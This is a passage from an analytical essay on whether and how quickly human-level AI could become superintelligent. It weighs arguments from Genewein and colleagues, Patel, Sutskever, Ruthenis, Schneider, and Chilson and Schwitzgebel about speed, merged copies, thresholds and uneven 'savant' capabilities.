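Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a job. If half the time is spent thinking and half waiting for deliveries, customers or test results, a system that thinks ten times as fast still needs 55% of the original time.

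This causes a problem for Genewein and colleagues' definition. A system can't finish a task in a tenth of the time if more than a tenth of the original time was waiting that nobody can shorten. Read strictly, the definition implies that no system could be superintelligent at finding out what a drug does over twenty years. It would make more sense to apply the tenfold speed-up only to the thinking, and to judge a system in the rest of the work by whether it gets better results in the same time. For example, it might choose its experiments so well that it needs one trial where people would need three in a row.

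Sutskever responded to Patel's argument by talking about the economy. He thought very rapid growth was quite possible once many fast learners were at work, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds. He also expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He neither accepted nor rejected Patel's claim that merging would produce a superintelligence.

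### Whether breadth makes thought deeper

Even if merging works perfectly, the system might know more without thinking any better. A quiz champion who memorises twice as many facts doesn't become better at proving theorems. In Bostrom's terms, copying leads most directly to a collective superintelligence. Faster computers could add speed, but a separate argument is needed to show that the quality of thought would also improve.

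Breadth can help solve some hard problems. A doctor may be unable to explain a patient's symptoms because she has never heard of a solvent that the patient uses at work. A system that had worked in both a hospital and a paint factory might link the symptoms to the solvent at once.

Many copies can also help if they think differently. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies solves it is 99.996%. But if all the copies fail for the same reason, 1,000 do no better than one.

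Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar language models can gain from working together. They think today's groups of AI systems benefit mainly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. Copies of a system would become more varied after six months in different jobs, but merging them into one system and copying the result would remove that variety. A developer might therefore want to keep some of the separate specialists.

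Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible limit called the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. According to this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. For example, they think a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If the hypothesis is right, each copy of such a system might stay near the human level, but a group of copies could still become superintelligent.

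The thought experiment doesn't show a difference between machines and people. Nobody alive in 1650 could have worked out general relativity by thinking alone, either. Physicists needed more than 250 years to run experiments and build on one another's concepts. A fairer comparison would give many copies of the model access to instruments, a way to share results and plenty of time. Lerchner also argues that computation can't discover basic new concepts without an agent that has experiences. This is a much stronger claim, and the Newton example does little to support it.

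Groups can do things that no member could do alone, such as designing every part of a passenger jet. They do this by coordinating as well as by combining their members' knowledge. AI groups may have an advantage in coordination. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI acting as chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

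So whether the fourth premise holds depends on how superintelligence is defined. Within months, a merged system could have a wider range of skills than any person, which might be enough to meet Sutskever's or Patel's definition. To outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, it would also need much deeper skill in each field and a good way for its copies to work together.

### The threshold dispute

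Patel assumes that a human-level learner could exist for some time before it became superintelligent. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that this stage may be very short or not happen at all. On this view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

Ruthenis compares general intelligence with Turing-completeness, the property that lets a set of rules carry out any computation. Rules that just miss this property can do much less. According to Ruthenis, humans can similarly model any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary. They need this ability because the world has many levels that follow different rules. A ball doesn't behave like the particles it is made of, and the rules of grammar have little to do with those of storytelling. Since an agent can't know in advance what the next level will be like, it has to be able to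 model anything.

The discussion of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* separates two things a system needs: a way to construct descriptions of new environments, and an algorithm that can use those descriptions to make practical plans. A system with only the first might describe a new field of science correctly but be unable to use the description.

Ruthenis accepts that a weak AGI is possible. Its general algorithm might have little computing power, and habits from earlier training might often override it. Modern humans similarly spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. But developers train language models with enormous amounts of computing power. Ruthenis fears that if a general algorithm formed inside such a model, it could gain control of those resources within a few steps of training and become strongly superintelligent. A weak AGI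 that did last for a while might behave so much like an advanced ordinary model that nobody would notice it.

The first person to comment on the post doubts that any such threshold lies ahead. Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. Even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule, meets it. If general intelligence is a similarly low bar, some neural networks from the 1990s may already have had it, and the rest is gradual improvement. The commenter adds that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required some core of general intelligence, but engineers found ways to break them all down into parts.

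Ruthenis replied that if general intelligence didn't exist, the world would be harder for us to understand. For example, we would see octopuses succeed by methods that no human could ever explain, whereas people seem able to work out how any animal thinks. This is some evidence that human understanding is very broad, but weaker evidence that it has no limits, because a pattern that nobody can grasp might look like noise, as LeCun suggested with his example of a gas.

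A threshold can also exist without causing a sudden jump. Suppose that each new idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas. If r is below 1, a single idea eventually produces

1 / (1 − r)

ideas in total, including itself. That is 2 ideas if r is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. There is a real threshold at 1, but the system's growing output gives warning before it gets there. Crossing the threshold doesn't determine the speed, either. If each round of ideas takes a month, an r of 1.01 doubles the output in almost six years, while an r of 1.5 doubles it in less than two months.

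Recent results are awkward for Ruthenis, who described language models' ideas as "stale" and expected systems short of AGI to be useless for new research. Genewein and colleagues' examples of recent AI work include faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the systems behind these results lack general intelligence, useful research doesn't require it. If they have it, they didn't become superintelligent at once, so AGI and superintelligence are further apart than Ruthenis expected. A defender could reply that the results only combine known ideas, or that the systems are weak AGIs that nobody has recognised. But if the theory is compatible with all of these possibilities, it is hard to test and is little help to developers in predicting a jump to superintelligence.

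### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Ruthenis and the critics disagree about how quickly a system could go from AGI to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether AI has to pass through a humanlike stage. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, she divides "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligence and savant systems. Savant systems are superhuman at some tasks and far below humans at others. GPT-5's uneven scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' test are a good example of this profile.

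Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Chatbots already do some things too well to qualify, so developers would have to make them worse at those things as well as better at others. Developers pursuing superintelligence have no reason to do that. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to come before superintelligence could be caught off guard.

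This is compatible with a single scale of intelligence, because a system could equal humans overall by being better at some tasks and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject the scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They see no neutral way to list all the possible goals and environments or decide how much each should count.

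Suppose that one system scores 95 for mathematics and 20 for memory, while another scores 60 for both. If the two abilities count equally, the second system has the higher average, by 60 to 57.5. If mathematics counts double, the first leads by 70 to 60. This dependence on weights is a serious problem for measuring exactly how far a system is from the human level. It matters less for superintelligence, because a system that beats people in every field beats them whatever the weights are. Applying Bostrom's definition requires a list of fields and some judgement about what "virtually all" means, but it doesn't require a single scale.

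Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar ways, sometimes within one field. For example, an image classifier that is usually very accurate may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors with optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A ridiculous mistake or a brilliant result on one kind of test therefore isn't enough to show whether a system has great general ability.

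They think savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI systems are built differently from us. A different design makes different strengths likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead anywhere. For example, a system might score between 20 and 200 in ten fields where people score 100. If every score rises tenfold, the lowest becomes 200. The system is as uneven as before, but it now beats people in all ten fields. Whether its weakest abilities can improve that much depends on what limits them.

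Uneven progress also affects how far AGI is from superintelligence. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and one system improves at all of them at the same rate. When it reaches the median human level, it isn't superhuman at anything and still has to get much better at everything. Another system becomes superhuman at each task before it starts the next. After 51 tasks, it has also reached the human level on most tasks, but it is already superhuman at those 51 and mainly has to learn the other 49. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

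Patel's merged copies would probably be uneven too, because they would learn much faster in jobs with quick feedback.
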